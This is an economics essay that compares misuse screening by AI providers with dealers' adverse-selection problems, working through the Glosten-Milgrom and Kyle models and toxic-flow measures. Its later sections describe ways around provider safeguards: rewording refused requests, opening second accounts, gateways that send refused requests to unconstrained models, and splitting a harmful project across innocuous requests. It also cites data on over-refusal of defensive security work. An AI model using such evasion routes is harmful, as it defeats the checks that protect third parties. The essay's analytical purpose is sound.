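# Adverse selection in financial markets as a model for AI providers that screen out misuse

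## Adverse selection, toxic order flow and the screening of AI requests

A dealer in a financial market loses money to traders who know more than the dealer does, and makes up the loss by charging every customer a little more. A company that offers an AI model to the public has a comparable problem. A few of its users want help with a cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen, and because the company usually cannot tell which ones, its precautions affect everyone. While the dealer relies mainly on price, the AI company rarely changes its price with the risk of a request and instead decides which requests to answer.

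Economists treat the dealer's problem as a case of adverse selection, in which the people most eager to deal on the offered terms are those who cost the other side most, and the other side cannot tell who they are. Health insurance is a common example. Suppose an insurer sells one policy at one price in a town where half the adults expect medical bills of $1,000 a year, the other half expect $5,000, and everyone would pay $500 more than their expected bills to avoid the risk. If the insurer charges the average bill of $3,000, the healthy adults don't buy, because they would pay at most $1,500. The remaining customers cost $5,000 each, so the insurer has to raise the price to $5,000. Half the town now has no cover, although each of those people would have paid more than they cost. In *The IO of Selection Markets*, Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2021) attribute this loss to the insurer having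 to base its price on the average cost of everyone who buys, which is more than a healthy person costs.

### The dealer's losses

A dealer, or market maker, posts a price at which it will buy an asset, the bid, and a slightly higher price at which it will sell, the ask. The gap between them is the spread. Some customers are liquidity traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. Informed traders trade because they privately know something about that value. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that informed traders are enough to produce a spread even when the dealer has no costs and makes no profit. A customer may accept the ask because the asset is worth more, so the dealer needs the spread to cover losses to informed traders, and the liquidity traders pay for it. If there are too many informed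 traders, no pair of prices lets the dealer break even and trading stops.

Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, give a simple formula for the spread. When good and bad news are equally likely, the opening spread equals the fraction of orders from informed traders multiplied by the gap between the asset's value after good news and its value after bad news. If a stock will be worth either $98 or $102, and one order in ten is informed, the dealer quotes a spread of 40 cents. If one order in five is informed, the spread is 80 cents.

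The standard academic definition of toxic order flow comes from the same paper, which Easley and colleagues first posted in October 2010. They define order flow as toxic when it adversely selects dealers who may not realise that they are trading at a loss. Toxic orders tend to lose money for the dealer who fills them because the sender knows more or acts faster. Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2015) use this definition in *Toxic Arbitrage* and give a much older example of the behaviour. In the 1990s, Nasdaq had a system that guaranteed automatic execution of small orders at a dealer's posted price. Professional day traders, who relied more on speed than on private information, used it to trade against prices that dealers had not yet updated.

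Currency banks had the same complaint by 2004, though they apparently didn't use the term yet. The Global Treasurer's *Switching Tracks* (2004) reported that banks were studying their clients so they could quote wider spreads to the predatory ones or cut them off altogether. A dealer who knew the customer could therefore already refuse to trade.

More informed trading does not always widen the spread. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) models a dealer who keeps learning about an asset's changing value from incoming orders. A rise in the share of informed traders widens the spread at first, but the dealer also learns faster from their orders, and in the long run the two effects cancel exactly. This result holds in the baseline model, but once Roşu adds public news, it depends on how persistent the news is. Still, the dealer gains information from informed orders, a benefit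 that the word "toxic" tends to hide.

Recent work on cryptocurrency markets is closer to the AI provider's position because the dealer can refuse orders. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second*, compare two defences: updating prices sooner, and declining orders that look informed. Using ether prices from June to August 2026, they calculate that a dealer who updates every twelve seconds must screen out at least 84.5 per cent of informed orders to match the spread of a dealer who updates every second and does no screening. However, their model assumes that the screen never turns away an ordinary order and that the volume of ordinary trading stays fixed whatever it costs to trade, and an AI provider cannot count on the equivalent of either assumption.

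### How an AI provider screens

A misuse request is one whose sender intends a harm the provider wants to prevent. All other requests are benign. The sender's intention is often unclear from the wording of the request. For example, a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller may come from a nurse or a poisoner. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that because safety systems lack this context, they sometimes choose arbitrarily, and so refuse legitimate questions and answer harmful ones.

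The most familiar tool is the model's own refusal. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but these refusals can depend heavily on a request's wording. The research group Scale Labs found that a model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests from people defending computer systems when the requests contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The pattern held even when the user had explained that the work was defensive. The model refused 18.9 per cent of requests about incident response (dealing with a break-in) and none about log analysis, which uses little of that vocabulary. A model can also use the language of refusal while giving substantial operational help. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) urges providers to look for such answers, since a simple count of refusals may miss them.

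Providers therefore add classifiers, separate automatic checks that score a request or an answer for signs of misuse. Anthropic runs them on every request to two of its Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Some flagged requests, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, get no answer. Others go to a fallback, a less capable model that answers instead. For example, a request to write code that exploits a security flaw may pass from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8.

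Other tools act on the sender. A provider can ban an account, which stops that user's benign requests along with the harmful ones. It can also disrupt an organised operation, as OpenAI says it did in a case of surveillance-related misuse that it named Operation Peer Review. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes that little detail is available on whether classifiers helped. Short of a ban, a provider can screen an account more or less strictly depending on its history, and Anthropic says it is working "account trust signals" into its safeguards. Users who have proved their identity and purpose can get looser screening through verified access programmes, which Anthropic runs for security work and the life sciences.

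Price does play a limited role in screening. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it refuses before giving any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits the charge to biology, the extraction of reasoning and the development of advanced language models, where its classifiers have their lowest false-alarm rates. Someone who probes the screen a thousand times therefore pays far more than a user who triggers one false alarm.

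Three quantities describe a screen and the traffic it receives. The catch rate, *t*, is the share of misuse requests that the screen flags. The false refusal rate, *f*, is the share of benign requests that it flags, including those sent to a fallback. The misuse ratio, *m*, is the number of misuse requests arriving for each benign request. Making a screen stricter generally raises both *t* and *f*. The limiting case is a screen that rejects everything, which Mike Loukides, writing in the newsletter O'Reilly Radar, describes as the only way to guarantee that nothing dangerous gets through.

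The misuse ratio strongly affects who bears the burden of screening. Suppose a provider receives a million benign requests and a thousand misuse requests (*m* = 0.001), and its screen has a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false refusal rate of 1 per cent. The screen flags 900 misuse requests and 10,000 benign ones, so more than nine in ten flagged requests come from people who intended no harm.

### What everyone else loses

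For traders, degraded service means wider spreads and thinner markets. Foucault and colleagues measured the effect on spreads in trading between the dollar, the euro and the pound in 2003 and 2004. They looked for moments when one exchange rate had moved on news and another had not caught up, which gave fast traders a chance to profit at a slow dealer's expense. Such moments made up about 41 per cent of the arbitrage opportunities they found. When that share was one standard deviation higher, spreads were about 3 per cent wider.

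Such a correlation could have other causes, so they also used a change in July 2003, when the trading platform began to let computer programs submit orders directly, which made fast traders faster. From this change, they estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the likelihood of a fast trader beating the dealer's update widened spreads by 0.08 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). The increase is tiny for any one trade, but it came to about $157,000 a day across the three currency pairs.

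A market becomes thinner when dealers offer to trade smaller amounts or withdraw. Easley and colleagues argue that order flow grew more toxic in the hours before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, and that this helped drive many dealers out of the market. Their evidence relies on a toxicity measure that they designed and have a financial interest in. The measure's value is disputed. Adadurov and colleagues cite work in which Andersen and Bondarenko attribute most of its forecasting power to a mechanical link with trading intensity.

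AI users' losses are more varied. A benign user whose request is wrongly flagged may get no answer, or a weaker answer from a fallback model. After a fallback at Anthropic, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same safeguards may trip again if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn automatic switching off, but then a flagged request pauses the conversation until they reword it or choose another model. Data retention is a less visible burden. To spot misuse spread over many conversations, a provider has to keep records that some users would rather it deleted. Identity checks take time and require people to hand over information about themselves and their work.

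These burdens differ economically from a spread. When a liquidity trader pays an extra 20 cents, the dealer receives it and can use it to offset losses to informed traders. When a screen refuses a chemistry student, the student loses an answer, and nobody gains anything that offsets the harm from misuse that gets through. The provider may still be right to accept that loss if the screen prevents enough harm.

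### Who leaves first

In the insurance example, the healthy adults left first because the policy was worth least to them. Benign AI users might likewise leave before those who intend misuse. Someone planning a fraud may reword a refused request or open a second account, while someone who wanted a quick explanation of a chemistry paper may go elsewhere. Suppose a new burden drives away a fifth of the benign requests in the earlier example but only 2 per cent of the misuse requests. The provider then receives 800,000 benign requests and 980 misuse requests. Total misuse has barely fallen, and the misuse ratio has risen from 0.001 to about 0.0012. If the provider responds to the higher ratio with heavier burdens, more benign users leave. No published work appears to have applied the analysis of toxic order flow to AI misuse. The nearest, *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning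 to Succeed* (2025), concerns clients who cannot observe the quality of an AI agent, rather than a provider that cannot observe a user's intentions.

The sorting could also run the other way. Einav and colleagues describe advantageous selection, in which the customers most eager to buy are the cheapest to serve. They give the example of long-term care insurance, which brokers joke is bought by the "healthy, wealthy, and anxious". A hospital or a software company may likewise value a strong AI model far more than a petty fraudster does. The fraudster may be content with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's screening. Much probably also depends on the kind of burden that screening imposes. An identity check may require some paperwork from an honest laboratory, while a criminal has to forge an institution. A refusal triggered by a word burdens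 both about equally, and the criminal may be more practised at avoiding the word.

Some benign users are looking for ways around refusals. *The safety penalty*, from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, sets out options for security professionals whose legitimate work is refused. One is to rent dedicated computing capacity that avoids the provider's filters. Another is to keep a leading commercial model for most daily tasks and install a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a smaller, unconstrained model. An attacker could install the same gateway. *The safety penalty* gives no count of how many people have followed its advice, but it suggests that users can keep using the provider for the work it accepts and take only the refused requests elsewhere.

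## Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, who can only change the price

When ordinary users leave an AI service, misuse makes up a larger share of the remaining requests. A dealer has the same problem whenever the spread widens, because a wider spread drives away liquidity traders. Glosten and Milgrom worked out how far this can go when the dealer can only change the price, and cannot refuse customers or find out who they are. They showed that a higher price can keep the market open under some conditions, but that the market closes when no price is enough.

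### One customer at a time

The dealer in the model is a specialist, which is the New York Stock Exchange's name for the dealer responsible for a particular share. The specialist posts a bid and an ask. A customer arrives, sees both prices, and buys one share, sells one share or leaves. The specialist can then change the prices before the next customer arrives. Customers are anonymous, but the specialist knows how common informed traders are. Because every order is for one share, its size doesn't reveal whether the trader is informed, though the same trader can come back and place more orders.

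The specialist has no costs, can hold any amount of stock or cash, and does not mind risk. Competition keeps the expected profit on every trade at zero. If one dealer posted an ask that left some expected profit, another dealer with the same information could post a slightly lower ask and take the customer.

Informed traders buy only when they know the share is worth more than the ask, so a purchase is good news about the share. The ask has to equal the expected value of the share given that the next customer buys at that ask. Likewise, the bid has to equal the expected value given that the next customer sells. With *V* for the value of the share, *A* for the ask and *B* for the bid:

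*A* = E[*V* | the customer buys at *A*]

*B* = E[*V* | the customer sells at *B*]

A dealer who quotes these prices never regrets a trade, because after selling a share, the dealer raises the estimate of its value to the price the customer just paid. But the definition is circular, since the ask depends on the mix of customers who buy and also affects that mix, and sometimes no price satisfies it.

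### A share worth $1 or $11

Glosten and Milgrom illustrate the model with a share that is worth either $1 or $11. Everyone knows the probability π that it is worth $11. Informed traders, whom the paper calls insiders, know which value it has, and they make up a fraction α of customers. Suppose π is 0.5, so the share is worth $6 on average. Suppose also that liquidity traders are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the price.

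If α is 0.1, a hundred customers include ten informed traders and ninety liquidity traders. Forty-five of the liquidity traders buy. The ten informed traders buy only if the share is worth $11, which happens half the time, so on average there are five informed buyers. The dealer loses 11 − *A* to each informed buyer and gains *A* − 6 from each liquidity buyer, and breaks even when

5 × (11 − *A*) = 45 × (*A* − 6).

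The solution is an ask of $6.50, at which the dealer expects to lose $22.50 to informed buyers and gain $22.50 from the others. The same calculation for sellers gives a bid of $5.50, so the spread is $1. If α rises to 0.2, the ask rises to $7, the bid falls to $5 and the spread doubles to $2.

These figures fit the formula from Easley and colleagues, in which the spread rises in proportion to the informed share. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives a similar linear relationship from axioms, one of which is that the contributions of different groups of informed traders add up. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) considers a dealer who sometimes mistakes a purchase for a sale, as could happen on a trading system that hides details of its orders. If the dealer makes this mistake with probability η and sets prices accordingly, the spread shrinks to 1 − 2η times its original size.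 Informed and liquidity traders both gain, and the trading system bears the cost. A spread can therefore be narrow because someone is absorbing the losses, rather than because informed trading is rare.

The dealer also learns from each trade. In the α = 0.1 example, after a customer buys at $6.50, the dealer raises the probability of the high value from 50 to 55 per cent and changes the quotes to $6.00 and $6.99. If the share is worth $11, purchases will outnumber sales and the price will climb. The dealer needs about 230 customers on average to become 99 per cent sure of the value, but only about 60 at α = 0.2. Doubling the proportion of informed customers therefore doubles the initial spread but cuts the learning time to roughly a quarter.

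### When liquidity traders can walk away

Most investors will not buy if the price is too high. Glosten and Milgrom therefore give a second version of the example, in which each liquidity trader multiplies the expected value of the share by a personal factor. The factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. It is high for traders who are eager to invest and low for those who need cash. The trader buys if the result is above the ask and sells if it is below the bid.

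Suppose now that the high value is unlikely, with π at 0.1, so the share is worth $2 on average. Half of the liquidity traders would buy at $2, a quarter would buy at $3, and none would buy at $4. An informed trader who knows that the share is worth $11 would buy at all of these prices. The dealer breaks even when

α × 0.1 × (11 − *A*) = (1 − α) × (1 − *A*/4) × (*A* − 2).

The left side is the expected loss to informed buyers. On the right, 1 − *A*/4 is the fraction of liquidity traders who still want to buy. The equation is quadratic, and competition pushes the ask down to the lower of its two solutions. The table compares this ask with the one needed if half of the liquidity traders bought regardless of price.

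| Informed share (α) | Ask if liquidity traders ignore the price | Ask if they respond to the price | Liquidity traders still willing to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.20 | $2.22 | 45% |
| 0.2 | $2.43 | $2.60 | 35% |
| 0.3 | $2.71 | None | None |

At α = 0.1, the response to price hardly matters. At α = 0.2, the dealer has to add 60 cents to the expected value, nearly three times as much as at α = 0.1, because there are fewer liquidity buyers to share the cost. At α = 0.3, no ask breaks even. The best ask is about $3.09, which still loses the dealer about 6 cents for each customer who arrives. A higher ask would leave too few liquidity buyers, and a lower one would collect too little from each. The dealer can break even only if α, the informed share, is no more than about 0.24.

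Glosten and Milgrom report that the buying side of the market closes at α = 0.3, but they don't give the value of π they used, and the result depends heavily on it. When π is 0.5, a break-even ask still exists at α = 0.3, at about $7.94, and one exists as long as not all traders are informed. With this π, the stock is worth $6 on average, so the keenest liquidity traders would pay up to $12, which is more than it can ever be worth. The dealer can therefore charge almost $11, lose very little to informed traders, and still find a few other buyers.

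When π is 0.1, by contrast, no liquidity trader will pay more than $4, but the dealer may be selling something worth $11. At α = 0.3, the buying side closes for any π between about 0.05 and 0.36, where the dealer's worst loss is uncommon but far larger than what ordinary customers will pay. It stays open below that range because the high value is too rare to ruin the dealer, and above it because ordinary buyers will pay enough.

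Price also works badly as a filter in this example. Raising the ask from $2 to $3 drives away half of the liquidity buyers and none of the informed ones. In real markets, many informed traders have a smaller advantage than in this example. Copeland and Galai pointed out that traders stay away if their information is worth less than the spread, and Adadurov and colleagues build on this. A wider spread can therefore stop some informed orders, but those orders would have cost the dealer least.

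### What widens the spread

By the paper's fifth proposition, three changes raise the ask and lower the bid. One is having more informed traders relative to liquidity traders, as in the examples above. Another is giving the informed traders better information. Suppose the tip in the first example is right only three times in four. With π at 0.5 and α at 0.1, a trader with a favorable tip values the share at $8.50 instead of $11. The dealer then loses less to each informed trader, and the spread is 50 cents instead of $1.

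The remaining change is in how strongly liquidity traders respond to price. If they need to trade today and will accept a poor price, the dealer can easily cover its losses to informed traders. If they can wait, each increase in the ask drives away some of the customers whose trades cover those losses.

Glosten and Milgrom's proposition describes the spread at one moment, given the same history of trading, and they warn against reading it as a comparison between markets over a long period. Over a longer period, the dealer's learning also affects the spread. In Roşu's model, for example, the share of informed traders eventually stops affecting it. However, Roşu assumes that uninformed traders are always willing to trade, so the market cannot close for lack of them. The result therefore offers little reassurance where ordinary customers can leave.

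Some evidence supports the basic mechanism. Biais, Glosten and Spatt, in *Market microstructure*, a survey of research on trading, cite findings that spreads on the New York Stock Exchange widen around company earnings announcements, when some traders probably know more than others. They also cite evidence that specialists lose money on the shares they hold and make it back through the spread. But one study they discuss estimated large adverse selection costs even for closed-end funds, where traders can have little private information about the fund's value. The usual methods may therefore attribute to informed trading some costs that have another cause.

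### Why a closed market stays closed

At α = 0.3 and π = 0.1, only the buying side of the market closes. Customers can still sell to the dealer at about $1.49. A single sale reopens the buying side, because the dealer treats it as bad news and lowers the probability of the high value from 10 per cent to just under 5 per cent. At that probability, the dealer breaks even with an ask of about $2.19.

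Glosten and Milgrom note that both sides of the market can close if the liquidity traders' personal factors lie in a narrower range, between 0.5 and 1.5. With π at 0.5, there is then no workable bid or ask once the informed share passes about 18 per cent. Because informed and liquidity traders all leave without trading, the dealer learns nothing from their leaving and has no reason to offer the next customer better prices.

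The market reopens only if the informed traders leave or some of their information becomes public in another way. Until then, the problem may get worse, because the informed traders can keep learning while the dealer does not. Glosten and Milgrom compare this with George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and the market for good cars may disappear. They add that the closure also harms later customers, because trades reveal information that would improve later prices. Neither the dealer nor the current customer takes that benefit into account.

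The market can close only if ordinary traders are free to leave. As Biais and colleagues explain, if some people trade whatever the price, a dealer can always charge them enough to cover the losses to informed traders. They also describe a model by James Dow in which the same population of traders can produce a narrow or a wide spread, depending on which one liquidity traders expect. If they expect a narrow spread, they trade heavily, so informed traders make up a small share of orders and the spread is narrow. If they expect a wide spread, many stay away and the spread is wide.

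### A dealer who averages across trades

Glosten and Milgrom attribute part of the waste to the requirement that the dealer break even on every trade. They argue that everyone in their example could be better off if the dealer had to accept losses on some trades and could recover them on others. For instance, an exchange might give a specialist some monopoly power but limit the spread.

*Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (Glosten, 1989) took up this idea. Competing dealers expect zero profit on every trade, but a monopolist can average profits across trades. Glosten found that the monopolist therefore provides a more liquid market when there is a lot of trading on private information.

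Glosten's model differs from the $1-or-$11 example, but the example shows how averaging can help. At α = 0.3 and π = 0.1, competing dealers bid $1.49 and offer no shares for sale. Suppose a single dealer lowers the bid to about $1.34. The profit on shares bought from customers is then just enough to cover the loss from selling shares at about $3.09. Sellers receive 15 cents less per share, but buyers can now buy. A competitor could ruin this arrangement by bidding $1.40, because all the sellers would go to the competitor and the first dealer would be left with the buyers, on whom it loses money.

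Without competitors, the dealer might still prefer to keep the profit from sellers and offer nothing to buyers. A limit on the spread would prevent that. The dealer may also have its own reason to accept losses. Leach and Madhavan show in *Price Experimentation and Security Market Structure* that a specialist may experiment with prices at a cost to draw out more informative orders. Dealers who share a market have less reason to pay for such experiments, because their rivals can use the results for free. A specialist may therefore keep a market open where competing dealers would not, though with wider spreads.

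Competition ended this kind of averaging in London. In 1997, the London Stock Exchange began to let the public compete with dealers by posting their own prices. According to a study by Naik and Yadav that Biais and colleagues cite, small trades had been subsidising large ones, and the subsidy disappeared after the reform as small trades became cheaper and large trades more expensive. But spreads fell significantly overall, so most customers may have been paying more for the dealers' market power than they gained from the averaging.

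There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that monopoly is generally better. Biais, Martimort and Rochet (2000), in *Competing Mechanisms in a Common Value Environment*, model a small number of dealers who each post a list of prices for different quantities. These dealers make some profit, unlike Glosten's competing dealers, and customers trade more than they would with a monopolist, and more still as dealers are added. The advantage of monopoly in Glosten's model therefore comes partly from comparing it with competition so strong that dealers cannot use profits on some trades to cover losses on others.

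Money from outside the market can also cover a dealer's losses. *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2012) models a company that pays a dealer to keep the spread on its shares narrower than competition would make it. The company may recover the payment when it first sells its shares, because investors will pay more for shares they can later trade cheaply.

The argument relies on a dealer's loss being an informed trader's gain. If the dealer sells a share worth $11 for $6.50, the dealer loses $4.50 and the buyer gains $4.50, so together they are no poorer. But the spread that covers the dealer's loss deters liquidity traders whose trades would have been worthwhile, and that is a real loss. Bessembinder and colleagues caution that a dealer who has to quote a narrow spread without compensation will eventually leave the business. They add that if informed trading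 is very likely, too narrow a spread can do harm, because trades based on information may take shares away from the people who value them most.

### Safe requests and one risky subject

An AI provider that charges everyone the same price already averages across its requests. Suppose it receives a million requests, of which 10,000 concern virology and the rest are everyday requests with no risk. Ten of the virology requests are misuse, each with an expected harm of $2,000, and every other request brings a benefit of $1. If the provider answers everything, the total benefit is $999,990 and the total expected harm is $20,000, so the average request is well worth answering.

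However, the virology requests taken alone bring $9,990 of benefit and $20,000 of harm. Since the provider can't tell the ten from the others, it would do more good by refusing the whole subject. The profit from everyday requests could keep the provider in business while it answered every virology request, but it would not undo the harm. In informed trading, one person's loss is another's gain. The same may be true of fraud, but nobody gains what the victims of a pathogen lose. Much of the harm may also fall on people who are neither customers nor owners of the provider, so it may not appear in the provider's accounts.

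Averaging makes more sense as a way to pay for screening. Suppose the provider could build a screen, for a fixed cost of $5,000, that stopped all ten misuse requests and refused nobody else. No real screen is that good, but assuming one makes the costs easy to compare. The total benefit after costs would be $994,990, more than from either answering everything or refusing virology. If only virologists paid for the screen, the charge would be about 50 cents a request. Some would leave, and the charge would rise for the rest, much as it does for the buyers in the $1-or-$11 example. If the provider spread the cost over all its requests, the charge would be half a cent each.

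Competitors could undermine this arrangement too. Adadurov and colleagues discuss research by Battalio and Holden on "cream-skimming", in which a trading firm keeps the customers it can cheaply identify as ordinary and sends the others elsewhere. The market that has to accept everyone then has a larger share of informed traders. Similarly, an AI company that refused all virology requests could avoid the cost of the screen and charge slightly less for everyday requests. Saving half a cent would probably tempt few users. But if screening were much more expensive, a provider that still served virologists could lose the everyday customers who help pay for it.

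## Kyle's insider, who hides in ordinary trading volume

Every order in Glosten and Milgrom's model is for one share, so an informed trader cannot choose an order size. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets a single insider choose. A larger order earns a profit on more shares but moves the price further against the insider. The best size depends on how much ordinary trading there is to hide in.

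### One round of trading

An asset has a current price *P*₀, which is the best public estimate of its value. Only the insider knows its true value *V*, which differs from *P*₀ by a random amount with standard deviation σᵥ. The noise traders, Kyle's version of liquidity traders, place orders that add up to a random quantity *u*, which is positive if they buy on balance and negative if they sell. It has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. Both random amounts are normally distributed and independent of each other.

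The insider orders a quantity *x* without knowing *u*. The market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*, and competition forces them to set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. Suppose the price moves in proportion to the total:

*P* = *P*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*)

Since *u* is zero on average, the insider expects to earn

(*V* − *P*₀ − λ*x*) × *x*.

The bracket is the profit per share, which shrinks as the order grows. Total profit is largest when *x* = (*V* − *P*₀)/(2λ), half the order that would push the price to *V*. The insider therefore orders β = 1/(2λ) shares for each dollar of mispricing.

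The market makers know that the insider behaves this way. Their best estimate of the value moves with the total order by the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the total:

λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) and solving gives

λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ) and β = σᵤ/σᵥ.

The insider's expected profit is (*V* − *P*₀)²/(4λ) when the asset's value is *V*, and σᵥσᵤ/2 on average over all values. Kyle proves that no other equilibrium exists in which both sides follow linear rules.

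Suppose σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 100 shares. Then λ is one cent, so each share ordered moves the price by a cent. If the asset is worth $2 more than its price, the insider orders 100 shares and expects to push the price up by $1 and earn the other $1 on each share, for a profit of $100. This is also the insider's average profit over all possible values of the asset.

In this example, the insider's orders and the noise traders' orders both have a standard deviation of 100 shares. When the market makers see a total of 100 shares, their best guess is therefore that the insider ordered 50. Kyle describes the noise trading as camouflage.

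### More ordinary trading means more cover

If σᵤ doubles to 200 shares, λ falls to half a cent. The market is now twice as deep, because it takes 200 shares instead of 100 to move the price by $1. But the insider also doubles the order. When the asset is worth $2 more than its price, the insider buys 200 shares, still expects to move the price by only $1, and makes $200.

Adding noise traders reduces each one's expected loss but increases their combined loss. Suppose the original noise comes from 100 independent traders, each with orders that have a standard deviation of 10 shares. Independent orders partly cancel out, so it takes 400 such traders to double the noise. Each trader's expected loss, λ × 10², then falls from $1 to 50 cents, but their combined expected loss rises from $100 to $200. The insider gains the full $200, because the market makers break even.

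The price is as accurate as before, because the insider trades more when there is more noise. One round of trading still removes half of the variance in the market makers' estimate, so nobody could tell from the accuracy of prices that the insider is earning twice as much.

When Kyle allows continuous trading over a day, the insider spreads the order over the whole day. The insider's expected profit rises to σᵥσᵤ, or $200 in the first example, and the price reflects all of the insider's information only at the end. In his lecture slides *Market Microstructure Invariance* (2023), Kyle points out that noise traders could use the same tactic and halve their losses by spreading their orders over a very short period.

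### When ordinary traders count the cost

Kyle's market stays open as long as there is any noise trading, because noise traders trade regardless of their losses. If σᵥ rises from $2 to $20, the market makers raise λ to ten cents and the noise traders lose $1,000 instead of $100, but they keep trading. The insider's profit also depends on them, and approaches zero as σᵤ does. *Rational Expectations and Market Microstructure in Financial Markets* (Cespa and Vives, 2008) describes the same result in a market with many competing informed traders. Without noise trading, the price reveals what the informed traders know, and they lose their advantage.

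Suppose the 100 noise traders in the first example trade only if the benefit, such as protection against a risk, exceeds the cost, and that their benefits range evenly from zero to $2.50. If all of them trade, each expects to lose $1, so the 40 with benefits below $1 leave. With less noise, λ rises, and the remaining 60 each expect to lose $1.29. Another 12 leave, the expected loss rises to $1.44, and the process continues until nobody is left. Modestly larger benefits can prevent this collapse. If they range up to $3, the departures stop when about 55 traders remain, each expecting to lose about $1.35.

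Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1991), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns*, study a related market in which everyone dislikes risk and the insider trades both to profit from private information and to hedge a risk. When the first motive outweighs the second, the outsiders refuse to trade and the market breaks down. This also happens when traders can use nonlinear trading rules.

Kyle's conclusion that more ordinary trading makes a market deeper also does not always hold when traders consider their costs. *Informed Speculation and Hedging in a Noncompetitive Securities Market* (Spiegel and Subrahmanyam, 1992) replaces the noise traders with hedgers who weigh their own interests. In this model, adding hedgers can make the market either more or less liquid. Each additional informed trader leaves hedgers worse off, even though the informed traders compete with one another.

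Ordinary traders may respond to price movements as well as to costs. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (Noh, 2026) adds traders who buy after price rises and others who sell after them. The market behaves much as Kyle described if these responses are weak, but strong responses can make the equilibrium unstable or allow more than one equilibrium.

### Measuring toxicity from the total

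Kyle's market makers learn from the total order flow alone. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara tried to do something similar in real markets with VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. They divide trading into buckets of equal volume and estimate how much of each bucket was initiated by buyers and how much by sellers. If buyers initiated 26,000 of the 40,000 contracts in a bucket and sellers 14,000, the imbalance is 12,000 contracts, or 0.3 of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this fraction over recent buckets. Traders with the same private news tend to be on the same side of the market, so a high VPIN may mean that many of them are trading.

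*The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) bases its account of the flash crash of May 2010 on a rise in VPIN. According to the paper, VPIN had reached its highest level in the history of the main S&P 500 futures contract by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. The paper also proposes a tradable contract based on VPIN that dealers could use to manage their risk.

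*VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) reproduced the rise in VPIN before the crash but found that it reached its record only after the crash was over. By their calculation, VPIN climbed from below 0.40 early in the day to about 0.53 just before the crash. It had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month. A dealer who withdrew at every such reading would have had many false alarms.

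VPIN rises mechanically with heavy trading because the original version labels all trades in a minute as buying or all as selling, depending on how the price moved. Suppose these labels are no better than coin tosses. If a bucket takes 40 equally busy minutes to fill, the average imbalance is about 0.13. If trading speeds up tenfold, so that the bucket fills in four minutes, the average is about 0.38. When Andersen and Bondarenko used blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, the measure's correlation with volatility became negative.

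Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) rejected the criticism in a reply also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They argued that Andersen and Bondarenko had attacked a method they did not advocate, and that independent research supported VPIN. By then they preferred a newer way of separating buying from selling. But Andersen and Bondarenko (2015), in *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity and Early Warning Signals*, found that this method was less accurate than a standard rule based on price changes. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they had already found that VPIN did not help predict volatility once they accounted for current volume and volatility. Dealers can already see both, so this is probably the most damaging objection in practice.

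### Looking at one client at a time

A dealer with an accurate measure of total toxicity still would not know which orders to avoid. Many currency brokers have better information, because they know which client sent each order. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) studies 462,023 euro-dollar trades by six clients of one broker. It counts a trade as toxic if the client could have reversed it at a profit within a set time. Of these trades, 6.6 per cent were toxic within a second and 69 per cent within a minute. Prices move up and down at random, so many of the toxic trades were probably just lucky.

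The researchers trained a neural network to predict which trades would be toxic, using market conditions and each client's position, recent trading and past toxic trades. For the client with the most trades, removing the client-specific information reduced the network's predictive ability by close to 20 per cent. But a benchmark using only the running average of past toxic trades did no better than chance. A client's history was useful when combined with the details of the trade.

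*Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) provides stronger evidence that toxicity belongs to particular accounts. Zhai studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every order with the address of the account, or wallet, that sent it. For each of 2,314 active wallets, Zhai measured how far the price moved in the wallet's favour in the ten seconds after its orders. The wallets' ranking on this measure over ten days in July 2026 had a correlation of 0.52 with their ranking over the next ten days.

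Most of the toxicity came from a small group. In the second period, prices moved by an average of 2.2 basis points in favour of the top tenth of wallets, and by 0.6 or less for each of the bottom eight tenths. Tracking the top tenth also improved forecasts of the next second's price change more than tracking any of 200 comparison groups of similarly active wallets did. However, Zhai could score only wallets with at least 100 suitable orders, and one person may control several wallets.

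### Harm spread over many requests

A harmful project on an AI service can resemble the patient insider's trading. It may consist of many requests that students or engineers also make every day, so no single request justifies a refusal and only the combination reveals the purpose. A screen that evaluates each request separately may miss the project, however accurately it interprets each one.

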